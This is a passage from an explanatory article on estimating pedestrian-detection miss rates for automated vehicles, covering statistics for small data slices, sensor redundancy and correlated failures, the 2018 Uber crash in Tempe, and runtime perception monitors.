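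γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here *d* is the variance of the group's estimate due to sampling, and σ² is the variance of the true differences between groups. Suppose a detector misses 8 of 20 wheelchair users, or 40%, while related slices average 20% and typically differ from that average by 5 points. The weight on the wheelchair users' own result is only 0.17, so their estimated miss rate drops to 23%. If the detector really does miss wheelchair users more often, shrinkage has removed most of that difference from the estimate.

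Kawano and colleagues tested the method on language models. Pooling alone barely improved the estimates. Most of the gain came from additional information about every item, including those without a human grade. In a test with satisfaction ratings from 1 to 100, this information helped narrow the average interval from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of groups with the least certain estimates. For pedestrians, the additional information might be each person's apparent size and contrast.

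The method also needs a random sample, or at least known selection probabilities. When the researchers sampled user-rejected answers at about twice the rate of other answers and ignored this in the analysis, collecting more answers did not remove the bias. A carmaker that mainly keeps recordings of hard braking would have the same problem.

### Bayesian estimates

Bayesian methods combine the test results with a prior, an assumption about the detector from before the test. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate recall separately for each combination of weather and time of day. Their prior counts as two imaginary people, one found and one missed. In fog at dawn or dusk, their YOLOv12 detector found 5 of 22 people, by coincidence the same counts as for the night trucks:

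estimated recall = (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 25%

The corresponding 95% interval runs from about 10% to 44%, only slightly narrower than the 8% to 45% for the trucks. A weak prior therefore hardly reduces the amount of data needed. It mainly prevents absurd estimates from tiny slices. For example, the test data contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates recall for that slice at 33%, with very high uncertainty, instead of 0%.

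A stronger prior would narrow the interval, but most of the narrowing would come from the developer's assumption. The detector found 65% of people on clear days. If the developer used that figure as a prior with the weight of 100 people, the estimate for fog would rise to 57%, although the detector found fewer than a quarter of the people in fog.

Herd and colleagues treat the foggy slice mainly as a gap in the data that calls for more testing or a restriction on driving. But its 22 people are already enough to show that recall is lower in fog, because even the top of the interval is well below the recall on clear days. However, the estimate is also sensitive to wrong weather labels. If faulty labels moved 1% of the people from clear days into this slice, its estimated recall would double to about 51%.

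### Simulation and targeted recording

Simulation can reduce the number of real recordings needed if the system succeeds and fails in the same scenes in simulation as in reality. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs real drives with reconstructions of the same scenes, then runs many more scenes in simulation only. It uses the additional runs to correct for an unusually easy or difficult set of real scenes. For the closest distance to other objects at intersections, 138 real samples paired with simulations gave the same precision as 807 real samples alone.

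The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9 in that test. With unlimited simulation, the method reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of real samples needed by 81%, but one of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%. *Sim2Val* measured how the car drove, and a simulator may predict driving much better than it predicts which pedestrians a detector misses in fog. The developer needs paired recordings from the critical slice to measure the correlation there.

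The remaining option is to record the rare condition on purpose. This distorts the average over all driving, but the developer can still measure the miss rate within the slice. The ACDC team needed 3.3 hours per image to label every object and surface by outlining it. Drawing bounding boxes takes less time, but the developer also has to find enough different people, places and nights. Twenty-nine recordings of the same wheelchair user on one street would not show that the slice meets a 10% limit.

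### Testing whether a threshold carries over

Choosing a threshold in one condition and using it in others might save a developer some of this work. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) test whether a limit met in one condition is still met in another. Their limit applies to the share of accepted detections in each frame that are wrong, averaged over frames, and doesn't cover misses. A detection counts as wrong if its box doesn't match a labelled car with an IoU of at least 0.5.

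Their detector combines four PointPillars networks and reports a car only if at least three of them agree. It then rejects detections with high uncertainty, using one of two measures. The first rises as the networks' boxes overlap less, and the second as their average confidence falls. The researchers choose an uncertainty threshold that meets the limit in one condition, keep it unchanged, and calculate a confidence interval for the error in the other condition. There are three outcomes:

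| Interval in the new condition | Outcome | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely at or below the limit | Applicable | Use the threshold if the detector also meets a limit on misses |
| Entirely above the limit | Not applicable | Choose another threshold, restrict the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere |
| Includes values on both sides | Not determined | Collect more independent recordings and treat the condition as unverified |

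If no threshold meets the limit even in the original condition, there is nothing to transfer.

Patel and Jung compared near with far detections on KITTI and nuScenes, and clear weather with rain on nuScenes. They divided near from far at the median distance, about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes. As a control, they also transferred thresholds between the two datasets, each with its own detector. They set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, plus exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They chose each threshold on one part of the data and tested it on another. They repeated this split five times, but always with the same recordings, so five matching outcomes are not independent confirmations.

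When the researchers counted frames as independent, 168 of 240 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the 10% limit, thresholds set at near distance often failed at far distance, and thresholds set in clear weather often failed in rain. Each change gave a "not applicable" outcome in at least four of the five divisions for at least one uncertainty measure. At the 1% limit, the transfer from near to far on KITTI failed in one division, and no transfer between clear weather and rain failed.

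At far distance, wrong detections rose from 34% to 76% of all detections on KITTI before any rejection, and the uncertainty measure became worse at separating them from correct ones. In rain, the measure separated them as well as before, but wrong detections still rose from 33% to 42%. A threshold chosen in clear weather for the 10% limit let through 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain. A developer who checked only how well the measure separated wrong detections from correct ones would have missed this problem. Rain may not be the whole cause, because the rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic.

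The frame-based results are warnings rather than proof, because neighbouring frames show the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one case, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided, all of them "applicable" at the exploratory 10% limit on nuScenes. In each condition, the 1% limit would have required at least 299 independent recordings without a wrong detection to choose a threshold, and another 368 to test it. The KITTI validation data contain 45 recordings and the nuScenes validation data contain 150, only 24 of which show rain in daylight.

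At the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds that passed the frame-based test kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, a threshold can meet the limit by rejecting almost all detections. On nuScenes, the detector had matched only 40% of labelled cars before this rejection, so a threshold that kept 29% of those matches would leave about 12% of labelled cars detected. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second limit on missed objects, which needs its own test and enough independent recordings in each condition.

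## How redundant sensors and models reduce misses, and when they fail together

Few developers can record enough encounters to show directly that a single perception model meets a very strict error limit. Redundancy offers another way to show that a car meets the limit. If the car has two ways of detecting a pedestrian, each can miss more often than the limit for the whole car allows, provided they seldom miss the same person. This is difficult to achieve because the weather, the training data and the software that receives the detections often affect both.

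### Four kinds of redundancy

A channel is one path from sensor data to a decision about what is on the road. Two channels can have almost everything in common or very little:

| Arrangement | Example | Failures it can cover | What the channels still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sensors | Two forward cameras | A broken camera, dirt on one lens | Darkness, fog and glare, usually also the model |
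| Different sensor types | Camera and radar | Conditions that harm one type more than the other | Often a fused model, the tracker and the planner |
| Different models on the same data | Two networks that process one camera's images | Some mistakes particular to one network | Whatever is missing from the image |
| Fully separate channels | Camera, lidar and radar, each with its own model and tracker | Most failures inside one channel | The scene and the brakes, sometimes also labels or a lane estimate |

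Werling and colleagues describe a simplified version of BMW's design, which has separate channels for camera, lidar and radar. Each channel tracks objects and checks whether an obstacle is closer than a safety distance that depends on speed. If at least two of the three request emergency braking, the car brakes hard. A fourth channel handles ordinary, comfortable driving and, in the real car, fuses data from all the sensors. The three simple channels take over only if the fourth doesn't react strongly enough. This lets the car use all the data for ordinary driving without making emergency braking depend on the fused model.

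### Early fusion, late fusion and voting

Early fusion combines the sensors before the system has detected any objects. In a typical network for camera, lidar and radar, it works as follows:

1. A separate part of the network turns each sensor's data into features.
2. The network arranges the features on a map of the road seen from above.
3. It joins the maps from all sensors.
4. Its last layers find objects in the joint map.

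Some researchers reserve the term "early fusion" for combining raw data and call this version feature-level fusion. In either case, a degraded sensor affects the data the system uses to detect every object. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) point out that such networks assume all their sensors work. Their own network uses attention, a mechanism that weights the sensors separately for each patch of the map, so it can rely on radar where snow has blocked the camera's view.

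In late fusion, a separate model for each sensor produces a list of objects. The software converts the lists to common coordinates, matches objects that are close together, merges the matches and decides what to do with unmatched objects. If one sensor stops detecting objects, the lists from the others remain intact. However, each model may discard faint objects before the software can compare them across sensors.

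Suppose a pedestrian really stands at one in 100 of the places the models examine. The camera and lidar models each give one such place a well-calibrated score of 40%. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, both discard it. But each sensor has raised the odds from 1:99 to 2:3, a factor of 66. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are:

(1/99) × 66 × 66 = 44, or a probability of about 98%

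Early fusion can learn to use such evidence. Late fusion can too if the models pass on their low-scoring candidates, but it then has more data to compare.

Voting is a simple form of late fusion that counts how many channels report an object or request braking. If one channel goes blind, a rule that accepts a report from any channel still works, but a rule that requires two channels to agree fails completely if there are only two. This is why BMW's example uses three.

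### How often two channels miss the same pedestrian

Suppose two channels each miss 15% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both channels miss 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. If the misses tend to coincide, the joint rate is higher. With p as the miss rate of each channel and ρ as the correlation between their misses, the formula is:

joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

At a correlation of 0, one channel is no more likely to miss a person when the other does, and at a correlation of 1, the channels always miss the same people.

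| Correlation ρ | Both miss, at 15% each | Both miss, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25% | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 2.4% | 11 in a million |
| 0.3 | 6.1% | 301 in a million |
| 0.6 | 9.9% | 600 in a million |
| 1 | 15% | 1,000 in a million |

Correlation between two channels' misses matters most when each channel rarely misses. A correlation of 0.01 makes joint misses eleven times as common as they would be if the channels were independent when each misses 0.1%, but it hardly changes the joint rate when each misses 15%. If each channel has miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the joint rate is roughly ρp when p is much smaller than ρ, so adding the second channel can't reduce misses by more than a factor of about 1/ρ.

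The voting rule also determines the number of false detections. In the next table, each channel misses 15% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1% of frames, and all errors are independent.

| Rule for accepting an object | Pedestrians missed | Frames with a false detection | Pedestrians missed if one channel goes blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels | 2.25% | 1.99% | 15% |
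| Both of two channels | 27.75% | 0.01% | 100% |
| At least two of three channels | 6.1% | 0.03% | 27.75% |

Accepting an object that either channel detects nearly doubles the false detections, and requiring both to agree nearly doubles the misses. The two-of-three rule reduces both kinds of error, but loses much of its advantage on misses when one channel fails. Requiring two channels to agree adds somewhat fewer misses when their misses are correlated, because they then detect more of the same people. At ρ = 0.3, the miss rate under this rule is 23.9%, compared with 27.75% when misses are uncorrelated.

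Correlation can arise even if neither channel influences the other. Suppose 90% of encounters happen in clear weather, where a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 5% of pedestrians. The other 10% happen in fog, where each misses 60%. Within each kind of weather, the misses are independent. Overall, each channel misses 10.5%, so multiplying the averages gives a joint miss rate of 1.1%. The true figure is:

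0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 3.8%

This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, all of it due to fog. In fog alone, both channels miss 36% of pedestrians. Multiplying the overall miss rates would hide this, so developers have to count joint misses separately in each critical slice.

### Common causes

Fog can make cameras and lidar fail together because it scatters the light that both depend on. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) describes radar as inherently resilient to poor visibility, which makes it a better complement to either sensor in fog than the other would be. However, sensors that work on different physical principles can still fail together. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar software both sometimes have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car even in clear weather.

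Training can also link channels that use different sensors. Paek and Kong train their camera model with depth measurements from lidar and train it to reproduce the lidar model's features. They mention that developers often use lidar as a reference when labelling data for other sensors. This saves work, but a person in dark clothes who returns no lidar echo may go unlabelled, and the camera and radar models would learn to treat such people as background. BMW's example trains each channel on its own dataset to make simultaneous failures less likely, but the datasets may still share some labelling errors if the same annotators follow the same rules for all of them.

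Calibration, here the measured position and angle of each sensor, is another shared dependency. If a camera is half a degree out of alignment with the lidar, their detections of a pedestrian 50 metres away will be about 44 centimetres apart. Late fusion may treat the two detections as different objects, and a rule that requires the sensors to agree could reject both, even though each sensor detected the pedestrian.

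Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, address small calibration errors during training. Their method matches a lidar-radar feature to the best candidate in a five-by-five neighbourhood of the camera's feature map, rather than to a single point. This raised average precision from 80.2% to 82.0% in one of their networks. A seven-by-seven neighbourhood lowered it to 79.4%, probably because it allowed matches with unrelated parts of the image.

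An error in a component that every channel depends on can make them all fail together. In BMW's example, all three channels depend on a lane estimate to determine whether an obstacle is in the car's lane, so a wrong estimate could make them all ignore it. AW-MoE, the lidar-radar detector with a separate expert for each kind of weather, similarly depends on the classifier that chooses the expert. When Lin and colleagues had the classifier use lidar data instead of the camera image, average precision in fog fell from 95.3% to 11.4%, even though the detector's lidar and radar data were the same in both tests.

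### Three sensor types and a fatal crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash happened shortly before 10 p.m. on a dry road with street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) case page, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car combined radar, lidar and a camera, as KPBS (2019) reported from the NTSB's findings.

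Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the report presented to the NTSB, according to which the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. A car at 40 mph (64 km/h) covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, but needs only about 32 metres to stop with a half-second reaction time and hard braking on a dry road.

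The system failed after it had detected her. It changed its classification of her several times, and *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the software didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around what it took to be a stationary obstacle. Moments later, it used lidar data to identify a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan.

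According to Smart Cities Dive, the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph, the car was then about 21 metres from her. Even if it had braked hard after a half-second delay, it would have hit her at about 43 km/h. But Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually.

Two other safeguards could have acted independently of this software. One was the Volvo's own automatic braking system, but Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had disabled it because it was incompatible with the self-driving system. The other was the safety driver, who was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's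 own assessment, but it fits the timeline, which shows that the car detected her early enough to stop.

A fourth sensor type would probably not have prevented the crash, because its detections would have gone to the same tracker. In BMW's example, each of the three channels has its own tracker and can request braking when an obstacle in the lane is too close. A reset in one channel would therefore not affect the other two, though a person still outside the lane might not trigger braking in any of them.

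### Whether redundancy reduces the testing needed

Developers use redundancy partly because it lets them test each channel against a looser limit. Werling and colleagues give the example of three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. After allowing for the small sample, they estimate miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, a two-of-three vote fails in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the complete system, the developer would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

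That advantage depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. A correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of sensors would make the estimated failure rate three to six times higher, depending on how often all three miss the same person.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate what this means for a target based on fatal accidents. In their most favourable case, automated cars must be ten times safer than human drivers, and perception errors may use half of the permitted risk. They assume that the test produces no failures and that any single channel is enough for the system to detect a road user.

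| Design | Labelled frames needed in the most favourable case |
|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million |
| Three channels with correlations of 0.01 | 5 billion |

The group trained pairs of neural networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs, to find out how independent their errors are. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Using a different architecture or different starting values made almost no difference.

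The networks' most confident errors coincided almost completely. Wrong labels may explain some of this, because two networks that give the right answer are both counted as wrong if the label is wrong. The true correlation would then be lower than the measured one.

The group also tested five networks together. On the letters, each network was wrong about 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 6 letters in a million, but they were all wrong on about 4% of the letters. In another test, each network saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a rough substitute for different sensors. This lowered the average correlation to about 0.25, but all five were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.09% if their errors had been independent.

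Penalising shared errors during training helped only a little. A mild penalty raised the combined accuracy of two networks by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Gottschalk and colleagues conclude from the lowest correlations they measured that redundancy could reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most. They also show that proving a sufficiently low correlation between two channels takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. A developer who claims that channels are independent therefore has to support the claim with arguments from the design as well as statistics, for example by showing that the channels use different physical signals, training data and trackers.

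The group acknowledges that its correlations can't be applied to a car's camera and radar, because the experiments used small networks and toy images. Real sensors differ much more than two views of the same digit, which should lower the correlation, but they also operate in the same fog and darkness. The argument about proving independence doesn't depend on the toy images, so it also applies to real sensors.

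### What radar and cameras add in bad weather

Most real-world comparisons of camera, lidar and radar in bad weather use K-Radar. Its radar is a "4D" type, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Lin and colleagues applied their weather-specific experts to a lidar detector, a radar detector and a combined one. Average precision for cars, with a required IoU of 0.3, was:

| Weather | Lidar | Radar | Lidar and radar |
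|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 64.4% | 84.2% |
| Fog | 93.5% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| Rain | 83.4% | 58.3% | 84.4% |
| Sleet | 56.2% | 64.0% | 72.9% |
| Light snow | 89.4% | 71.2% | 90.2% |
| Heavy snow | 57.3% | 65.0% | 64.0% |

Adding radar to lidar raised the score by almost 17 points in sleet and about 7 in heavy snow, but by no more than 2 in the other conditions. In heavy snow, the combination scored slightly lower than radar alone. The combined detector has a different base network from the other two, so small differences between the columns mean little. All three detectors use the camera image to choose the expert.

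Better training can provide most of the gain that fusion appears to add, as it did for this lidar detector in rain. Without the experts, the detector scored 64.5% and the lidar-radar detector L4DR scored 79.2%, a difference of about 15 points. With experts, lidar alone reached 83.4% and the combination reached 84.4%, a difference of only 1 point.

Using the camera to help detect cars, as well as to choose the expert, made little difference to the score. The score rose from 84.2% to 84.7% in normal weather, stayed at 95.3% in fog, and fell from 84.4% to 84.0% in rain and from 64.0% to 63.7% in heavy snow. Using the camera for detection also slowed processing from 12.4 to 10.0 frames per second.

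Paek and Kong offer a cleaner comparison because they used one trained network for every combination of sensors. During training, they optimised it for all seven combinations of camera, lidar and radar, so that it would learn to work without any of them. Average precision for cars was:

| Sensors | All weather | Normal | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 47.3% | 40.7% | 45.9% | 56.5% |
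| Lidar | 73.0% | 73.0% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3% | 77.7% | 74.4% | 65.4% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 79.3% | 78.8% | 74.2% | 65.8% |
| All three, with a damaged camera | 77.6% | 78.2% | 74.4% | 65.4% |
| All three, with a damaged lidar | 58.9% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 58.2% |

Here too, radar helped most in sleet and heavy snow, where it added 10 to 11 points to lidar. A damaged camera had little effect, because the network scored about the same as it did with lidar and radar alone. A damaged lidar lowered the score by about 20 points over all weather. Most of the car's accuracy in this test depended on lidar, even though it had three types of sensor. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to how well the others can replace one that fails.

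These scores don't show how often lidar and radar miss the same car. To find out, researchers would have to compare which cars each sensor missed in the single-sensor tests. The results also exclude pedestrians, who return a much weaker radar echo than cars.

Fusion also helps less in weather missing from the training data. Li and colleagues tested detectors in heavy snow after training them on data that contained no snow. The radar detector RTNH reached an average precision of 31.6% for boxes seen from above. L4DR, which also uses lidar, reached 31.7%, and two other lidar-radar detectors reached 30.4% and 24.4%. Lidar still helped with full three-dimensional boxes, where RTNH scored 11.1%, about half of L4DR's score.

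### When a degraded sensor makes fusion worse

A detector can perform worse with a blinded camera than with no camera. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF. They left the lidar and radar feature extractors unchanged and trained only the camera part and the layers that combine the features and detect objects. They grouped K-Radar's 58 recordings by the state of the camera image. The view was clear in 21 recordings and partly covered in 28, and in the other 9, rain, snow or fog obscured the whole image.

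| Detector | Clear image | Partly covered | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar only | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| L4DR with camera | 80.2% | 78.1% | 55.6% |
| L4DR with camera and reliability map | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar only | 68.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 70.4% | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| 3D-LRF with camera and reliability map | 72.2% | 74.5% | 38.4% |

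The figures are average precision for detecting cars in bird's-eye view. Adding the camera improved both detectors when the image was clear but made both worse when it was obscured, with 3D-LRF losing 8 points. Scores without the camera were also much lower in the recordings with obscured images. The scenes differ, but these lower scores are consistent with the weather that obscured the camera's view also weakening the lidar.

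The group's remedy is a reliability map, which estimates how useful each part of the camera image is. During training, the method compares camera features with lidar-radar features from the same place. It learns that they should match in clear images and not in obscured ones, then uses the degree of match to teach a small network to recognise unreliable regions from the camera image alone. With R as the estimated reliability, from 0 to 1, the detector multiplies each camera feature by:

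0.2 + 0.8R

A region with a reliability of 0 keeps only a fifth of its strength. Weakening unreliable regions this way removed nearly all the harm from obscured images and let the detectors use the clear parts of partly covered images.

When the group trained the reliability map only to improve detection, without the comparison between sensors, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6% to 76.4%. The version trained with the comparison estimates only the camera's reliability, so it wouldn't help if ice covered the lidar. When images are fully obscured, it only brings the detector back to about where it was without a camera.

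Attention doesn't always prevent this harm either. In Paek and Kong's network, adding the camera to lidar lowered the score for buses and trucks from 54.9% to 53.0% across all weather conditions. Under overcast skies, where a camera should work well, the score fell from 74.8% to 60.1%. The network had fewer examples of buses and trucks than of cars, which may have made its weighting of the sensors less reliable.

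### Cameras alone or several types of sensor

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and moved to cameras alone. Waymo fuses cameras, lidar and radar in one model. Mobileye, a driver-assistance supplier, developed a system for driverless cars with two separate channels, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar, and calls this design "True Redundancy".

Supporters of camera-only systems argue that people drive by sight and that road signs, markings and signals are designed for it. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car, which gives the carmaker more driving data for training. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that relying on cameras alone is safer, because when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, the system has to decide which to trust and may choose wrongly. Park and colleagues found that conflicting data can make a detector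 perform worse.

The same results also weaken the argument, because the reliability map removed most of the harm. Disagreement between sensors can even be useful, since it shows that at least one of them is wrong. But if fog hides a pedestrian from every camera, their outputs will all show a clear road, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

The best argument for using several sensor types is that more training can't recover what a sensor physically fails to detect. Lidar supplies its own light at night, and radar works through fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera. A car that relies on cameras could slow down in fog until it can stop within the distance it sees, as a careful driver would, but only if it recognises how far it can see. Whether Tesla's cars do this is one of the issues in the US investigation of the company.

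The K-Radar results don't settle this dispute. Paek and Kong's camera reached an average precision of only 14.8% for cars, compared with 73.0% for lidar, but they used a single forward camera, reduced its images to 704 by 256 pixels and trained the model only on normal and overcast scenes. A car with cameras on all sides and a model trained on data from a large fleet could do far better.

Unlike a single fused model, Mobileye's design lets engineers test each channel separately. Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure in one of every 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. With a correlation of 0.01, that rises to about once in a million hours. Separate channels also can't combine faint evidence as early fusion can, so both may miss a pedestrian who is barely visible to each.

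## How a vehicle detects degraded perception and what it does next

Developers check the error limit for a slice on recordings in which annotators have marked the pedestrians. A car on the road has no such labels, so it can't calculate its own miss rate. If it misses the only person on a street, its list of objects looks the same as on an empty street. The car therefore needs other signals that tend to change when misses become more frequent, early enough for it to slow down, alert a driver or stop.

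### A limit the car can check

A developer can link a slice limit to such a signal before release by measuring the miss rate at different levels of the signal. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians within the stopping distance at a visibility of 300 metres, 5% at 150 metres and 12% at 80 metres. If the slice limit is 10%, the miss rate crosses it somewhere between 150 and 80 metres, so a cautious developer would have the car treat its perception as degraded once visibility falls to 150 metres. The car then checks the visibility instead of the miss rate. This works only if a given visibility corresponds to the same miss rate on the road as in the recordings, and Patel and Jung's tests showed that a threshold set in one condition can easily fail in another.

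A safety monitor makes this check. Ferreira and colleagues describe it as a component that detects when the system violates a safety property and triggers a corrective action. It should be simple, so that engineers can make it very reliable. For a mobile robot in a factory, the monitor can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A car can't use this rule, because it should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A distance measurement doesn't distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. Monitors for cars therefore often examine the trained model's input, internal features or output.

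### Blocked sensors and poor visibility

Some monitors examine the sensor data before the perception model uses it. Dirt on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, so software can look for regions that don't change. It can also detect glare by counting pixels at the maximum value.

The software can estimate visibility by comparing the contrast of similar objects at different distances. If the lane markings 40 metres ahead have half the contrast of those 20 metres ahead, the fog halves contrast every 20 metres, and by Koschmieder's law the visibility is just under 90 metres. This method works only if the markings are similarly bright and the fog is fairly uniform, and the estimate may come too late if the car is about to enter a much denser patch.

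These signals describe the image, but a pedestrian can be hard to detect even in a good image. SMIRK's filter, for example, rejected the road worker in clear daylight. A small obstruction can also hide a pedestrian, as a 3-millimetre water drop on the windscreen did in Jobert and colleagues' test. At night, a black region in the image may come from a blocked lens or an unlit field.

### Distance from the training data

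Another type of monitor measures how much the current data differ from the training data. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three semantic segmentation networks, which assign each pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mainly from German cities.

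For each class, they collected up to a million correctly classified training pixels. They calculated the average output μ for these pixels and a matrix S that describes how the outputs vary. The distance of a new pixel with output *o* from its predicted class is:

d = √((*o* − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (*o* − μ))

The monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a pixel's scores are from the average for correctly classified pixels. For a single score, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If correctly classified road pixels score 0.95 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, a pixel that scores 0.85 is five standard deviations away. The monitor rejects pixels whose distance exceeds a threshold.

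The researchers then asked how much of the image was left if the error on the remaining pixels could not exceed 15%. They defined error as one minus IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class.

| Test images | Error before rejection, DeepLab (ResNet-101) | Pixels kept, DeepLab (ResNet-101) | Pixels kept, PSPNet | Pixels kept, DeepLab (MobileNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 19% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
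| KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe) | 25% | 93.5% | 86.2% | 46.4% |
| A2D2 (southern Germany) | 31% | 42.7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.6% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | 0.07% | 0.16% | 0.01% |

On images similar to the training data, rejecting one or two percent of the pixels was enough to meet the error limit. On the American images, even the best network had to reject more than 99% of them, which would leave a car practically blind. Keeping half of the pixels there would have required an error limit of about 29%.

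The distance also became worse at separating wrong pixels from correct ones. A common measure of this separation is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for random guessing. For PSPNet, this measure fell from 0.89 on the new Cityscapes images to 0.63 on the American ones. On several datasets, a stricter threshold raised PSPNet's error because it removed correct pixels first.

The comparison is unfair to the networks because the datasets also differ in camera position and in how annotators define the classes. It also overstates the monitor's performance, because the researchers varied the threshold separately for each image, which a car can't do while driving. Henriksson and colleagues assumed the 15% limit to illustrate the method and didn't derive it from a tolerable risk.

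The method also uses the network's final percentages to calculate the distance, so it has the same weakness as softmax. Because the dog in the earlier example got the same percentages as an ordinary pedestrian, it would also get the same distance. Monitors that use the raw scores or earlier layers can avoid this failure.

In Patel and Jung's 2026 lidar tests, meeting a 1% limit on wrong detections similarly meant rejecting most of the correct ones. After a rejection, the car may brake unnecessarily if its planning software treats the region as a possible obstacle, but treating the region as empty turns an uncertain detection into a miss, as SMIRK's filter did. Henriksson and colleagues recommend that the vehicle proceed with caution after a rejection.

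### Disagreement and lost objects

A car with several models or sensors can check whether they report the same objects. Under some conditions, it can also estimate how many objects each one misses without labeled data. Suppose the camera and the lidar each detect 90 pedestrians, and 81 appear on both lists. The lidar found 81 of the camera's 90, so if the two sensors miss pedestrians independently, the lidar misses about 10% of all pedestrians. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from the number of animals they catch twice.

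Now suppose that another 25 people in dark coats were standing in the fog and neither sensor detected them. The two lists and the 10% estimate stay the same, but the lidar has missed 35 of 125 people, or 28%. Shared failures make the sensors look more reliable than they are. Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments suggest that models that use the same images are an even weaker check.

Even in a car with one sensor, the tracker can signal degraded perception. A vehicle ahead can leave the lane or disappear behind a lorry, but if several tracked objects vanish at once, the likely cause is the car's own perception. The signal arrives late because the tracker first has to rule out a brief gap in detection. In Salay and colleagues' example, the tracker dropped a vehicle after nine missed frames, almost a second at ten frames per second. The signal also depends on the car having already detected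 something. On an empty road in fog there are no tracks to lose, and a pedestrian the model never detects doesn't trigger the alarm.

False alarms limit the usefulness of all these signals. A monitor that checks ten frames per second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them will raise 36 an hour. Developers can require a signal to persist for a second before the car reacts, which removes isolated false alarms, but at 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres in that time. They can also combine signals, so that a slight loss of contrast counts for more when tracked objects are disappearing too. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch, rather than by how well they recognise unfamiliar data.

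### How much warning each response needs

The right response depends partly on the cause. According to Ferreira and colleagues, a backup sensor can help when a camera fails, but not when a person is wearing clothes unfamiliar to the model. If an object belongs to a class the model wasn't trained to recognize, the car shouldn't wait for the same model to identify it. Slowing down helps in all these cases.

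The stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed *v* at which a car can stop within the distance *d* at which it reliably detects obstacles:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

Here *t* is the reaction time, again half a second, and *a* is the deceleration.

| Reliable detection distance | Highest speed, dry road (7 m/s²) | Highest speed, slippery road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
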